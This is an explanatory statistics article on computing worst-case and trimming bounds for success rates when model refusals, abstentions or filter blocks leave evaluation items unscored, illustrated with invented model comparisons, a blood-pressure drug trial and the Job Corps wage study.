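# Bounds on success rates when refusals or abstentions leave evaluation items unscored

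## Unscored items and the success rates one might want to know

When a language model refuses a task or replies that it does not know, evaluators have no success or failure to record. An analyst can treat the missing results as unknown and calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest success rates consistent with the recorded results and a stated assumption. Statisticians and economists developed this method before language models existed, for clinical trials that patients leave early and for job-training experiments in which people without jobs have no wage to compare.

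An item is one question, task or scenario in an evaluation. An arm is one of the conditions being compared, such as a model, a prompt version or a medical treatment. An item is unscored in an arm if it has no recorded success or failure there, for any reason. A refusal occurs when the model declines a task or its provider's filter blocks it. An abstention is a response such as "I don't know" or "I can't tell" in place of an answer.

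### Two models and 100 items

In an invented test of 100 items, model A answers 90 and gets 63 right, or 70% of its answers. Model B answers 60 and gets 48 right, or 80%. The publisher releases only these totals, not which items each model answered. The totals don't establish that B is better by 10 points, because the two rates cover different sets of items.

Suppose, though, that A answered every item that B answered, and that on those 60 items the two models got the same 48 right. A also tried 30 harder items that B skipped, and got 15 of them right. That gives A 63 out of 90 and B 48 out of 60, as published, and yet the models did equally well wherever both answered. Other splits fit the totals too:

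| What B skipped | A right on the 60 shared items | A right on its other 30 | B right on the 60 shared items | B minus A on shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder items | 48 | 15 | 48 | 0 points |
| Much harder items | 54 | 9 | 48 | −10 points |
| Easier items | 36 | 27 | 48 | +20 points |

If A answered every item B answered, the published gap equals B's lead on the shared items plus one third of the drop in A's success rate from the shared items to its other 30. The fraction is one third because those 30 items make up a third of A's 90 answers. In the middle row, B trails by 10 points on the shared items and A's rate drops 60 points, from 90% to 30%, so the published gap is −10 + 60/3 = 10 points.

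Something similar happened on a real test, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, half of which have no valid option. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered (0.540) and abstained the most, on 69% of all questions and 63% of those with a valid option. The other seven models scored between 0.261 and 0.379. One of them, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.291 and abstained on about 1% of questions. Every answer to a question without a valid option is wrong, so a model that never abstains cannot score above 0.5, and some of Astra's lead comes from the questions it didn't answer.

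### Four rates and the questions they answer

"Which model is better?" can mean several things, and for A and B the answer changes with the meaning.

| Quantity | A | B | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes over all items, non-answers counted as failures | 63% | 48% | How often does a user who sends an item get a right answer back? |
| Answered-only rate: successes divided by answered items | 70% | 80% | How far can a user trust an answer that has arrived? |
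| Full-set rate: share of all items that would be successes if the model answered every one | unknown | unknown | What could the model do if it had to answer? |
| Difference on always-answered items, those both models would answer | unknown | unknown | Which model does better on work that both will take on? |

The published totals are enough to compute the top two rows, which rank A and B in opposite orders. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists another measure called effective reliability, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by all items. A has 63 right and 27 wrong, and B has 48 right and 12 wrong, so both score 36%. Anthropic reported a similar near-tie between two of its own models. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly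 lower net score.

Counting non-answers as failures keeps the denominator the same for every model and removes any gain from skipping hard questions, but not all evaluators do this. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, leaves refusals out, then checks the result by filling each gap with the most common response to that item. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from answering some test prompts, evaluators could either use an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article on the episode, distinguishes a "pure" score, meant to isolate Fable 5's own capability, from a "practical" score that includes refusals and substitute answers. A buyer could reasonably want a different score from a researcher studying dangerous capabilities.

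Drug regulators have faced the same choice. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, recommends that planners define the estimand, the precise quantity they want to know, before choosing a method. Three of its strategies correspond to rows of the table. A composite strategy counts the interrupting event, such as stopping a drug because of side effects, as a failure. A hypothetical strategy uses the outcome that would have occurred without the event, as in the full-set rate. A principal stratum strategy can restrict the comparison to patients who would avoid the event, much as the last row keeps only always-answered items.

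The guideline requires anyone planning to use a hypothetical strategy to specify the hypothetical scenario, and this requirement also works well for model evaluations. "If the model had to answer" could mean deleting an "I don't know" option, switching off a provider's filter or retraining the model, and each could give a different success rate on the full set.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that gives values for several of these rates. They gave three models 1,000 true-or-false reasoning questions, once with only those two options and once with "Unknown" as a third. With two options, the models averaged about 79% right. With three, they chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and right answers fell to about 60% of all questions. Dividing that 60% average by the average share of questions answered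 gives an answered-only rate near 91%. The same models on the same questions therefore score 60%, 79% or 91%, depending on which rate is used. The 79% is a full-set rate only if that means the rate when the "Unknown" option is removed.

### Potential outcomes and the four groups of items

Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes, which are the results an item would produce under each arm, whether or not anyone observes them. Each item in the example has two potential outcomes for model A, S(A) and Y(A). S(A) is 1 if A would answer the item and 0 if not, and Y(A) is 1 if A's answer would be right and 0 if wrong. S(B) and Y(B) are defined the same way for model B. The full-set rate for A is the average of Y(A) over all items. The answered-only rate is the average of Y(A) over items with S(A) = 1, and the share of all items with a recorded success is the average of S(A)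 × Y(A). The difference on always-answered items is the average of Y(B) − Y(A) over items where S(A) and S(B) are both 1.

The two S values sort the items into four groups. A skips 10 items and B skips 40, which leaves a little room for the sizes:

| Group | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by both | 50 | 60 |
| Answered only by A | 40 | 30 |
| Answered only by B | 10 | 0 |
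| Answered by neither | 0 | 10 |

The right-hand column is the case worked through above, in which A answers every item that B answers. This assumption is called one-directional selection or monotonicity, and the trimming bounds in a later section depend on it.

Only the always-answered items allow a like-for-like comparison of answers. A's 90 answers include items that B would skip, so the two answered-only rates describe different sets of items. In statistical terms, the comparison conditions on whether an item was answered, which depends on the model. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, work through the medical version, a trial in seriously ill patients whose outcome is quality of life a year later. If the treatment keeps some very frail patients alive while their counterparts in the untreated arm die, the treated survivors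 may look worse off although the treatment harmed nobody. Gonçalves and colleagues show that the difference between survivors in the two arms can be nonzero even when the treatment makes no difference to any patient who would survive either way. Random assignment does not prevent this, because who survives is determined after assignment.

Two language models can attempt the same item, so anyone with the item-by-item records can pick out the items that both models answered and compare the models directly on those. Doctors can't do this, because a patient receives one treatment and nobody can observe both of that patient's S values. The comparison is less clean if a model answers an item on one run and refuses it on the next. Evaluators can't identify the groups if they have only published totals, or if each arm received different items.

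The arms of a comparison can also be different wordings given to the same model. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 items written in formal notation and accepted some of those written as prose. An experiment on whether formal wording improves accuracy would have no formal answers from that model to score.

### Refusal, abstention, partial abstention and technical failure

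The reason an item went unscored is relevant to what its result might have been. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish safety refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request even though it may be able to comply, from epistemic abstention, in which it lacks a basis for a reliable answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports some evidence for this distinction inside the open-weight models it examined, where the two share a commitment to decline but features specific to each emerge in the final layers. However, Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for any refusal to answer, so an abstention rate in one publication may include what another counts as safety refusals.

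An explicit abstention is fairly easy to recognise. *AbstentionBench* (2025) gives its judge model, the language model that classifies responses, a list of phrases such as "I don't know" and other expressions of high uncertainty. A partial abstention, in which the model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess, is harder to classify. Wen and colleagues suggest weighting the two parts of such a response. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot evaluation of questions that the supplied material only partly covers, applies a stricter rule, under which a hedged claim still counts as a claim. It also separates refusals from withheld answers, since otherwise a model that refuses more would look more careful. If five of B's 40 non-answers were hedged guesses, the stricter rule would give B 65 answers instead of 60, and its answered-only rate would change even though its responses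 were the same.

Technical failures should be counted separately. *EnigmaForge* distinguishes provider-side filtering, transport failures and invalid responses. Of 600 attempts each, Kimi K3 lost 157 to transport failures and none to filtering, while Claude Fable 5 lost 206 to filtering and one to transport. A filter blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. Counting the blocks as failures would limit its overall score to about 2%, which would mostly reflect access to the model and reveal very little about its ability to solve puzzles. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that runs from chat to robot control, counts filter blocks as refusals, which makes sense for a safety test because the user receives no dangerous plan either way.

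Sorting non-answers by machine introduces errors. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite engaged with the moral question but declined to rate it on a numeric scale in 118 of the 121 responses flagged as refusals.

### Missing at random

Results are missing completely at random if a model's chance of answering an item is unrelated to whether it would succeed on it. B's 60 answered items would then be a fair sample of the 100, and its 80% success rate on them would be a good estimate of its rate on the full set.

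A weaker version of the assumption, missing at random, requires skipping to be unrelated to success only among items that share some recorded feature. Suppose half the 100 items are history and half are chemistry. B answers 40 history items and gets 36 right (90%), and answers 20 chemistry items and gets 12 right (60%), for a total of 48 out of 60 (80%). If B's skipping is unrelated to success within each subject, then its rate is about 90% on all the history items and about 60% on all the chemistry items. Since the subjects have equal numbers of items, the full-set rate is about 75%. This five-point correction depends on the assumption, which cannot be tested from the answered items alone because the test would require the missing results.

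The assumption is usually false for abstentions, because a model is meant to abstain on the items it would get wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the decision to abstain on 1,000 answerable questions as a function of the model's earlier confidence and the question's difficulty, and estimates the confidence level at which answering and abstaining are equally likely. Evaluators seldom record this kind of confidence.

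Making a model answer the questions it skipped gives more direct evidence. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a system built on Qwen3-8B was right on 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer. It was right on 10.94% of the questions on which it had abstained when it was made to answer them. Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and reran the questions on which their models had picked it, and the models got about 66% right. That is below the 79% they got on all the questions, so the abstentions leaned towards harder ones, but well above the 50% expected from guessing. An evaluator who filled B's 40 gaps with a figure from one of these experiments could be badly wrong in either direction.

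Refusals break the assumption differently, because they depend on an item's subject. In the single-turn part of *SayDo*, a provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 episodes, 27 of them from one task, in which the plan would mix bleach with hydrochloric acid. Recording each item's subject only partly helps, because a filter that blocks nearly everything on a subject leaves few answers for estimating the rest. A refusal also does not imply that the model would have failed. The few items that got past the filter for Claude Fable 5.1 in *EnigmaForge* included several of the hardest in the collection, and the model did well on them.

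### Hidden and undefined outcomes

Every unscored item so far has had a hidden outcome, meaning a result that somebody could in principle find out. A multiple-choice question has a right option whether or not the model picks one, and Ling and colleagues uncovered their models' missing results by asking again. Other outcomes are undefined. For example, a person without a job has no wage, and an essay that nobody wrote has no quality. ICH makes the same distinction for clinical trials. It says that measurements after a patient's death do not exist and that analysts should not generally treat them as missing data.

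The line is harder to draw in practice. *Topics requiring clarification* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) is a list of problems compiled after more than five years of using the guideline. It contrasts a patient who missed a clinic visit but still had a blood pressure that day with a dead patient, who has none. It also reports that practitioners disagree about badly handled laboratory samples. Some class them with the events that affect whether a measurement exists, and others regard them as ordinary missing data.

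A refused essay is also a borderline case. Someone could switch off the filter and grade the resulting essay, but whether that reveals a hidden outcome or tests a different system depends on what the evaluation is about. A reasonable test is whether one can name a change that would produce an answer without altering what is being studied. Deleting an "Unknown" option will often pass this test, but retraining a model so that it no longer refuses often will not. If no acceptable change exists, the full-set rate has no meaning for those items, because they have no outcome to fill in as a success or failure. The difference on always-answered items is still meaningful, since those items have a real outcome in both arms.

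### A range that more data will not shrink

Suppose the outcomes of B's 40 unscored items are hidden. B's full-set success rate is 48% if it would fail all 40 and 88% if it would succeed on all 40. Without an assumption about the skipped items, the totals give no reason to prefer one value in that range to another. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a range of values rather than a single one. Charles Manski did much to develop the approach from 1989 onwards. Counting every unscored item as a failure and then as a success, as here, gives the worst-case bounds derived in the next section. Trimming bounds instead apply to the success rate on the always-answered items, and are calculated by dropping the best and then the worst results from the arm that answers more.

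Sampling error is separate from the uncertainty caused by unscored items. If the items are a random sample from a large pool, B's answered-only rate of 80%, based on 60 answers, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 90%. If the test had 10,000 items with the same proportions, B would answer 6,000 and get 4,800 right, and the interval would shrink to about 79% to 81%. The range for the full-set rate would still be 48% to 88%, because 4,000 items would be unscored. Only some of the missing results, or an assumption about them, can narrow that range. On the smaller test, 48% and 88% are themselves estimates from 100 items, so a careful analyst adds a margin of sampling error outside each end.

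## Worst-case bounds: a blood-pressure trial with missing outcomes

Worst-case bounds grew out of a dispute over *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male*, a survey by Alfred Kinsey and two colleagues. In 1950 the American Statistical Association appointed a committee of Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey to appraise the survey's methods. In *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report* (1953), they examined its interviewing, sampling and analysis. In a fuller version published in 1954, they considered how far a survey estimate could be from the truth if nobody knew anything about the people who had declined to answer. According to Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Cochran played the idea down in a 1977 textbook because the possible errors were too large to be useful.

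Manski turned the idea into a general method in two papers. The 1989 paper derived the range of values that a population average could take when some outcomes are missing and the analyst assumes nothing about them. The 1990 paper did the same for the average result of a treatment, where outcomes are missing for everyone who received something else.

### The bound on one rate

Write a for the share of items that a model answered, p for its success rate on those items, and q for the success rate it would have on the rest. Then:

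full-set rate = a × p + (1 − a) × q

The evaluation gives a and p but no information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting q to 0 gives the lower bound, ap, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound, ap + (1 − a). For model A in the running example, a is 0.9 and p is 0.7, so the bounds are 63% and 73%. For model B, a is 0.6 and p is 0.8, so they are 48% and 88%, as before. These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without a further assumption or more data, because the published totals are consistent with every value from the lower bound to the upper.

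The distance between the bounds is 1 − a, the unscored share, however large the test is. Dominitz and Manski (2024) show how wide that range can be with an election poll in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. In the summer of 2024, pollsters for the New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 registered voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. If we assume nothing about the voters who didn't respond, Trump's share could have been anywhere from about 0.7% to 99.4%, and calling more people at the same response rate would not have narrowed that range.

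Some analysts have to publish a single number anyway. Dominitz and Manski show that the midpoint of the bounds has the smallest worst-case error. B's midpoint is 68%, which can be wrong by at most 20 points, whereas its answered-only rate of 80% would be 32 points too high if B would fail every item it skipped. Their formula for the "total margin of error" also allows for sampling:

total margin of error = ½ × √(a²/N + (1 − a)²)

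Here N is the number of answers. B's total margin of error is 20.4 points with 60 answers, and would still be 20.0 with 6,000 answers and the same answered share. A's midpoint is also 68%, but that is no evidence that the models are equally good. The midpoint limits the largest possible error but doesn't indicate which value in the range is most likely.

The method also works for scores with fixed limits. If graders rate essays from 1 to 10, an analyst can fill every gap with a 1 and then with a 10, and the bounds on the average will differ by nine points times the unscored share. An outcome without an upper limit, such as the time a task takes, has no upper bound on its average, because a single missing task could have taken any length of time. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) shows that medians and other quantiles can still have bounds. Suppose the times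 for B's 60 answers were recorded and the other 40 times were missing. The 50th shortest of the 100 times would be the 10th shortest recorded time if the missing times were all shorter than the recorded ones, and the 50th shortest recorded time if they were all longer.

### The bound on a difference

The lowest possible value of B minus A is B's lower bound minus A's upper bound, or 48 − 73 = −25 points. The highest is B's upper bound minus A's lower bound, or 88 − 63 = +25 points. The interval is 50 points wide, which is the sum of the two unscored shares.

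Such a comparison has a definite winner if one model's lead, with every non-answer counted as a failure, is larger than the other model's unscored share. A leads by 15 points on this count, 63% to 48%, but B left 40% of the items unscored and could pass A by succeeding on enough of them.

Both ends of the range from −25 to +25 are possible, since A could succeed on every item it skipped while B failed on every item it skipped, or the reverse. Subtracting one pair of bounds from another doesn't always give a sharp result. The interquartile range, for instance, is the difference between the upper and lower quartiles of one set of scores. The upper quartile is highest when the missing scores are high, but the lower quartile is lowest when those same scores are low. Manski calls the looser limits from subtraction "outer bounds".

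His 1990 paper dealt with a harder case, in which doctors or patients choose between two treatments without randomisation. Each patient's outcome under the other treatment is missing, so the two missing shares add up to 100% and the bound on the difference in success rates is 100 points wide. The bound always includes zero. In the worst case for treatment B, every patient who received B would have succeeded under treatment A, so B's success rate cannot be higher than A's, and the same argument applies with the treatments swapped.

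Random assignment removes most of this width. If chance determines who takes a drug, the patients who took it are a fair sample of everyone in the trial, so their results can be used to estimate how the other patients would have done on it. The remaining width comes from patients in the drug's group whose outcomes nobody recorded.

### The hypertension trial

Joel Horowitz and Manski analysed a trial with missing outcomes in a 2000 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had randomly assigned 1,292 men with high blood pressure to one of six drugs or a placebo. Doctors first looked for a dose that would bring a man's diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) below 90 millimetres of mercury, then checked whether it stayed at or below 95 over a longer period. A treatment succeeded if the man's pressure met both targets.

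Horowitz and Manski also wanted separate success rates for patients with low, medium and high renin response. Renin is a kidney enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, and renin response was their covariate, or recorded background characteristic. Outcomes were missing for 51 men (3.9%) and renin measurements for 80 (6.2%), with four men missing both.

Leaving renin aside, the counts give these worst-case bounds for each treatment:

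| Treatment | Men assigned | Recorded successes | Missing outcomes | Success rate among recorded outcomes | Bounds on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | 185 | 130 | 7 | 73.0% | 70.3–74.1% |
| Clonidine | 178 | 110 | 6 | 64.0% | 61.8–65.2% |
| Atenolol | 178 | 106 | 11 | 63.5% | 59.6–65.7% |
| Prazosin | 188 | 97 | 14 | 55.7% | 51.6–59.0% |
| Hydrochlorothiazide | 188 | 100 | 4 | 54.3% | 53.2–55.3% |
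| Captopril | 188 | 96 | 6 | 52.7% | 51.1–54.3% |
| Placebo | 187 | 57 | 3 | 31.0% | 30.5–32.1% |

Diltiazem's lower bound is above every other treatment's upper bound, so its group had the highest success rate of the seven whatever the men's missing outcomes were. All six drugs also did better than the placebo, and diltiazem's success rate was between 38.2 and 43.6 percentage points higher than the placebo's.

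Some rankings depend on the missing results. Prazosin looks slightly better than hydrochlorothiazide among recorded outcomes, 55.7% to 54.3%, but it has 14 missing results and hydrochlorothiazide has four. If all the missing results were failures, the order would reverse, 51.6% to 53.2%. The difference between clonidine and atenolol could also have either sign, with bounds of −3.9 and +5.6 points.

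Breaking the results down by renin response makes the bounds wider, since a man with no renin measurement could belong to any of the three renin groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 men on one drug have a recorded high renin response and a recorded outcome, and 40 of them succeeded. Another ten have recorded outcomes, six successes and four failures, but no renin measurement. The success rate among high-renin men is lowest, at 40 out of 64 (62.5%), if the four failures had a high renin response and the six successes did not. It is highest in the opposite case, at 46 out of 66 (69.7%). The bounds are about seven points apart even though no outcome is missing. A missing outcome also widens the bounds more in a smaller group, by 1.7 points in a group of 60 men compared with about half a point in a group of 185.

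Horowitz and Manski derived sharp bounds for these combinations of missing outcomes and covariates. They also gave a version under the assumption that covariates are missing completely at random. In this trial, that would mean that whether a man's renin measurement was missing had nothing to do with his renin response or his outcome.

### Confidence intervals when the answer is a range

The bounds in the table describe the men in the trial. A doctor choosing a drug for other patients also has to allow for chance in who joined the trial and which group they entered. Diltiazem outperformed atenolol by at least 4.5 points, but that figure has a standard error of about five points, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another. So the trial doesn't establish that diltiazem is better than atenolol for such patients in general. Every drug's lead over the placebo is large enough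 to hold after allowing for this variation.

Horowitz and Manski constructed confidence intervals that contain the whole range between the true bounds with a chosen probability. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed intervals that contain the true rate with that probability. These intervals can be shorter because the true rate is a single point within the range and is easier to cover than the whole range.

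An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of an estimate, leaving a 2.5% chance that the truth is above the interval and a 2.5% chance that it is below. When the lower and upper bounds are far apart, the true rate can be close to only one of them. If it is close to the lower bound, there is almost no chance that it is above the distant upper end of the interval. The whole 5% risk of error can therefore go to the lower end, where an allowance of about 1.645 standard errors is enough. The analyst doesn't know which bound the true rate is near, so they use the same allowance at both ends. Stoye (2007) states in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that a 90% interval for the range is a 95% interval for the true value.

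For bounds that are closer together, the critical value (the number of standard errors to allow) is somewhere between 1.645 and 1.96. Imbens and Manski find it by solving this equation for C:

Φ(C + w/SE) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

In the equation, w is the estimated distance between the bounds, SE is the larger of their standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. C is 1.96 when w is zero and falls towards 1.645 as w grows relative to SE.

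Diltiazem's bounds are 3.8 points apart, with standard errors of 3.4 and 3.2 points. The equation gives a critical value of about 1.67, and the interval runs from 64.7% to 79.4%. The placebo's bounds are 1.6 points apart, with standard errors of about 3.4 points, so the critical value is higher, about 1.78, and the interval runs from 24.5% to 38.2%. Model B's bounds are 40 points apart, so a critical value of 1.645 is enough. If the 100 items are a random sample from a larger pool, B's interval is about 40% to 93%. A critical value of 1.96 would have given 38% to 94%, so using the smaller value makes little difference when most of the uncertainty comes from unscored items.

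Using 1.645 whenever anything is missing can make the interval narrower when a result is lost, even though the analyst then has less information. Suppose a test has 100 recorded results and a standard error of five points, so its ordinary 95% interval is 19.6 points wide. If one result went missing and the analyst switched to 1.645, the interval would shrink to about 17.5 points. Its chance of containing the true rate would also be below 95%. Imbens and Manski's equation avoids both problems by changing the critical value gradually.

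In 2009, Stoye showed that Imbens and Manski's general proof depended on a condition they had not noticed. When the true distance between the bounds is close to zero, the estimate of that distance must be unusually precise. Unscored items satisfy this condition, because if a model never skips an item in the whole pool, no sample will contain a skipped item. The condition can fail when the two bounds are estimated separately, because the estimated upper bound may then fall below the lower one by chance. Stoye also gives an interval for that case. The interval is empty if the estimated bounds cross by a wide enough margin, which is a sign that the assumptions behind the bounds may be wrong.

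### The complaint that the bounds are too wide

Cochran's objection is easy to sympathise with. A buyer who learns that B's full-set rate is between 48% and 88%, and that B could be 25 points better or worse than A, still doesn't know which model to choose. Manski says many researchers think empirical work is useful only if it produces a single estimate.

Manski replies that the data alone can't give a more precise answer, so any extra precision has to come from an assumption. Analysts usually assume that results are missing at random. In its simplest form, this assumption puts B's success rate on the full set at exactly 80%, and the recorded results can't refute it. Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

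He recommends starting without assumptions about the missing outcomes and then adding credible ones to see how much each narrows the range. For models A and B, the steps might look like this:

| Assumption about the skipped items | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63–73% | 48–88% | −25 to +25 points |
| Success rate no higher than on answered items | 63–70% | 48–80% | −22 to +17 points |
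| The same, and a success rate of at least 25% | 65.5–70% | 58–80% | −12 to +14.5 points |
| Success rate equal to that on answered items | 70% | 80% | +10 points |

The second row's assumption is plausible for abstentions, since the models in Ling and colleagues' experiment did much worse on the questions they had skipped than on those they had answered. It is harder to defend for safety refusals, because a model may decline a task that it would find easy. The 25% floor in the third row is the expected score from guessing on four-option questions, but a model can do worse than that if the wrong answers are tempting. Only the last row gives a definite winner, and it requires the strongest assumption of the four.

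A range that includes zero can still guide a decision. Manski favours the minimax-regret rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the buyer cares only about the full-set rate. With no assumptions, choosing either model risks a loss of up to 25 points, so the two tie. Under the second row's assumptions, choosing A risks up to 17 points and choosing B up to 22, so the rule picks A. Under the third row's assumptions, choosing A risks up to 14.5 points and choosing B up to 12, so it picks B. The choice therefore depends on which assumptions the buyer accepts.

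Comparing groups with different missing results can also narrow a range. In an example of Manski's, three doctors' records give bounds on their patients' survival rates of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If we can credibly assume that all three groups have the same survival rate, that rate must be within all three ranges, and therefore between 50% and 60%. Those limits come from the two widest ranges, so the result would be the same without the narrowest.

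Another remedy is to collect some of the missing results. In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) combine worst-case bounds with double sampling, in which researchers try again to get outcomes for a random sample of the missing cases. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 of B's 40 skipped items at random and obtains answers to 18 of them, nine of which are right. The success rate on the 20 items is between 45% and 55%. Applying that range to all 40 skipped items puts B's full-set rate between 66% and 70%, before allowing for sampling error in the follow-up. The method works only if the evaluator can get the answers without changing the system under study.

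Manski's reply is convincing about where precision comes from, but some bounds are still too wide to be useful. The hypertension trial had few missing outcomes, so its bounds were narrow enough to rank diltiazem first in the sample. B skipped 40% of its items, so its bounds can't answer most questions about the full set without follow-up or a defensible assumption.

Researchers sometimes avoid wide bounds by estimating a different quantity. Economists, for example, often estimate a treatment's effect only among people whose treatment would change with some outside factor, such as those who would join a programme only if they won a place by lottery. Manski objects that this gives up relevance for certainty, because policymakers usually need to know about a broader population. The same objection could apply to trimming bounds, which describe only the always-answered items. The objection is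 weaker when the skipped items have no outcome, as with the wages of people who have no job.

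## Trimming bounds: a job-training experiment in which only the employed have wages

Job Corps is a US government programme that gives schooling and job training to people aged 16 to 24 from low-income households. Most participants live at one of its centres. A typical stay lasts about eight months and includes about 1,100 hours of teaching, roughly as much as a year of high school. In the mid-1990s the US Department of Labor paid for a randomised evaluation. Four years after random assignment, applicants who had not been offered a place were earning about $200 a week, and those who had were earning about $27 more.

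Weekly earnings can rise because people are paid more per hour or because they work more hours, including people who would otherwise have had no job. If the whole gain came from extra work, the teaching may not have improved anyone's skills. Comparing hourly wages in the two arms doesn't settle the question, because only employed people have an hourly wage and Job Corps changed who was employed.

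The economist David Lee proposed a way around this problem in *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes* (2002). The method drops some of the lowest wages, and separately some of the highest, from whichever arm has more people in work. His full analysis of Job Corps is in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008), published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009.

### Who had a wage

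The evaluators randomly divided 80,883 eligible people who first applied between November 1994 and December 1995. They kept a control group of 5,977 out of the programme for three years. Everyone else could enrol but didn't have to, so the experiment measures the effect of being offered a place rather than of enrolling. Interviewers followed the control group and 9,409 members of the programme group for four years. Lee analysed the 9,145 people with complete weekly records of hours and earnings, 3,599 in the control group and 5,546 in the programme group.

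Incomplete records are a different problem from joblessness, because more persistent interviewers could have completed the records but could not have found an hourly wage for someone without a job. By week 90, the two arms had lost nearly the same share of people to incomplete records, about 18% each.

At first the offer reduced employment, since many people in the programme arm were still in training. In week 45, 34.2% of the programme arm and 42.2% of the control arm had work. By week 208 the programme arm was ahead, at 60.7% against 56.6%. Its workers then earned about 3.4% more an hour than those in the control arm, but the offer had also changed who worked, so the two groups of workers may not be comparable. If Job Corps drew people with poor prospects into low-paid jobs, 3.4% would understate the effect of training on the wages of people who would have worked anyway.

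Economists often deal with this by finding a variable that affects whether people work but doesn't directly affect their pay. Lee could find none in the Job Corps data. Education, arrest record and past employment all predicted who had a job in week 208, but they could also affect wages.

### Finding the always-employed

Every applicant belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether they would have a job in week 208 with an offer from Job Corps and without one:

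| Group | Works with an offer | Works without an offer | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always employed | Yes | Yes | 56.6% |
| Employed only with an offer | Yes | No | 4.1% |
| Employed only without an offer | No | Yes | 0% (by assumption) |
| Never employed | No | No | 39.3% |

The shares come from the two employment rates and two assumptions.

Random assignment justifies the assumption that the two arms differ only by chance, so that each group makes up the same share of both arms. The other assumption is one-directional selection, which here means that nobody is out of work because of the offer. This assumption could fail because, as Lee points out, career counselling might persuade some people to go back to education instead of taking a job.

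If nobody is out of work because of the offer, then every worker in the control arm is always employed. The always-employed therefore make up 56.6% of the control arm, and random assignment implies the same share of the programme arm. Since 60.7% of the programme arm had work, the other 4.1% must have had jobs because of the offer. As a share of the programme arm's workers, they come to:

trimming share = (60.7 − 56.6) / 60.7 = 6.8%

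The remaining 93.2% of the programme arm's workers are always employed, but the data don't show which workers they are.

The control arm needs no adjustment because everyone employed in it is always-employed. Their average wage is what the always-employed earn without an offer, and because assignment was random, it is also a fair estimate of what those in the programme arm would have earned without one. Apart from sampling error, the only unknown is what the always-employed earn with an offer.

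### Dropping one tail, then the other

An invented experiment with ten people in each arm shows the next step. In the control arm, four people work and earn $8 an hour on average. In the programme arm, five people work, at $5, $6, $8, $9 and $12 an hour, and one of them has a job only because of the programme. The other four average $8.75 if that person is the $5 worker, $7 if it is the $12 worker, and something in between otherwise. The programme's effect on the average wage of the always-employed is therefore between −$1 and +$0.75 an hour.

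Lee did the same with 6.8% of the programme arm's workers. He measured wages in natural logarithms, so a difference of 0.03 means roughly 3%.

| Programme workers included | Their average log wage | Control workers' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.031 | 1.997 | 0.034 |
| All but the lowest-paid 6.8% | 2.090 | 1.997 | 0.093 |
| All but the highest-paid 6.8% | 1.978 | 1.997 | −0.019 |

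The offer therefore changed the hourly pay of the always-employed by somewhere between −2% and +9%. Allowing for sampling error with Imbens and Manski's method widens this range to about −5% to +11%. Most of the sampling error in the trimmed averages comes from estimating what share of wages to drop.

Zero is inside the bounds, but Lee argues that it is the wrong benchmark for a programme that taught nothing. The offer added the equivalent of 0.72 of a school year to people's time in education and training, which reduced their work experience. Wages at their age were growing by about 8% a year, so a useless programme would have left participants about 5.8% behind. Both the bounds and the confidence interval exclude a loss that large. The argument assumes that a year of training delays wage growth by a full year. If the delay were half as long, the benchmark would be −2.9%, which is outside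 the bounds but inside the confidence interval.

Lee also calculated worst-case bounds from the same data, filling in every missing wage first with $2.46 an hour and then with $15.96. The difference in log wages then ranges from −0.746 to 0.802, which means the offer could have cut hourly pay by more than half or more than doubled it. This interval is 14 times as wide as the trimming bounds.

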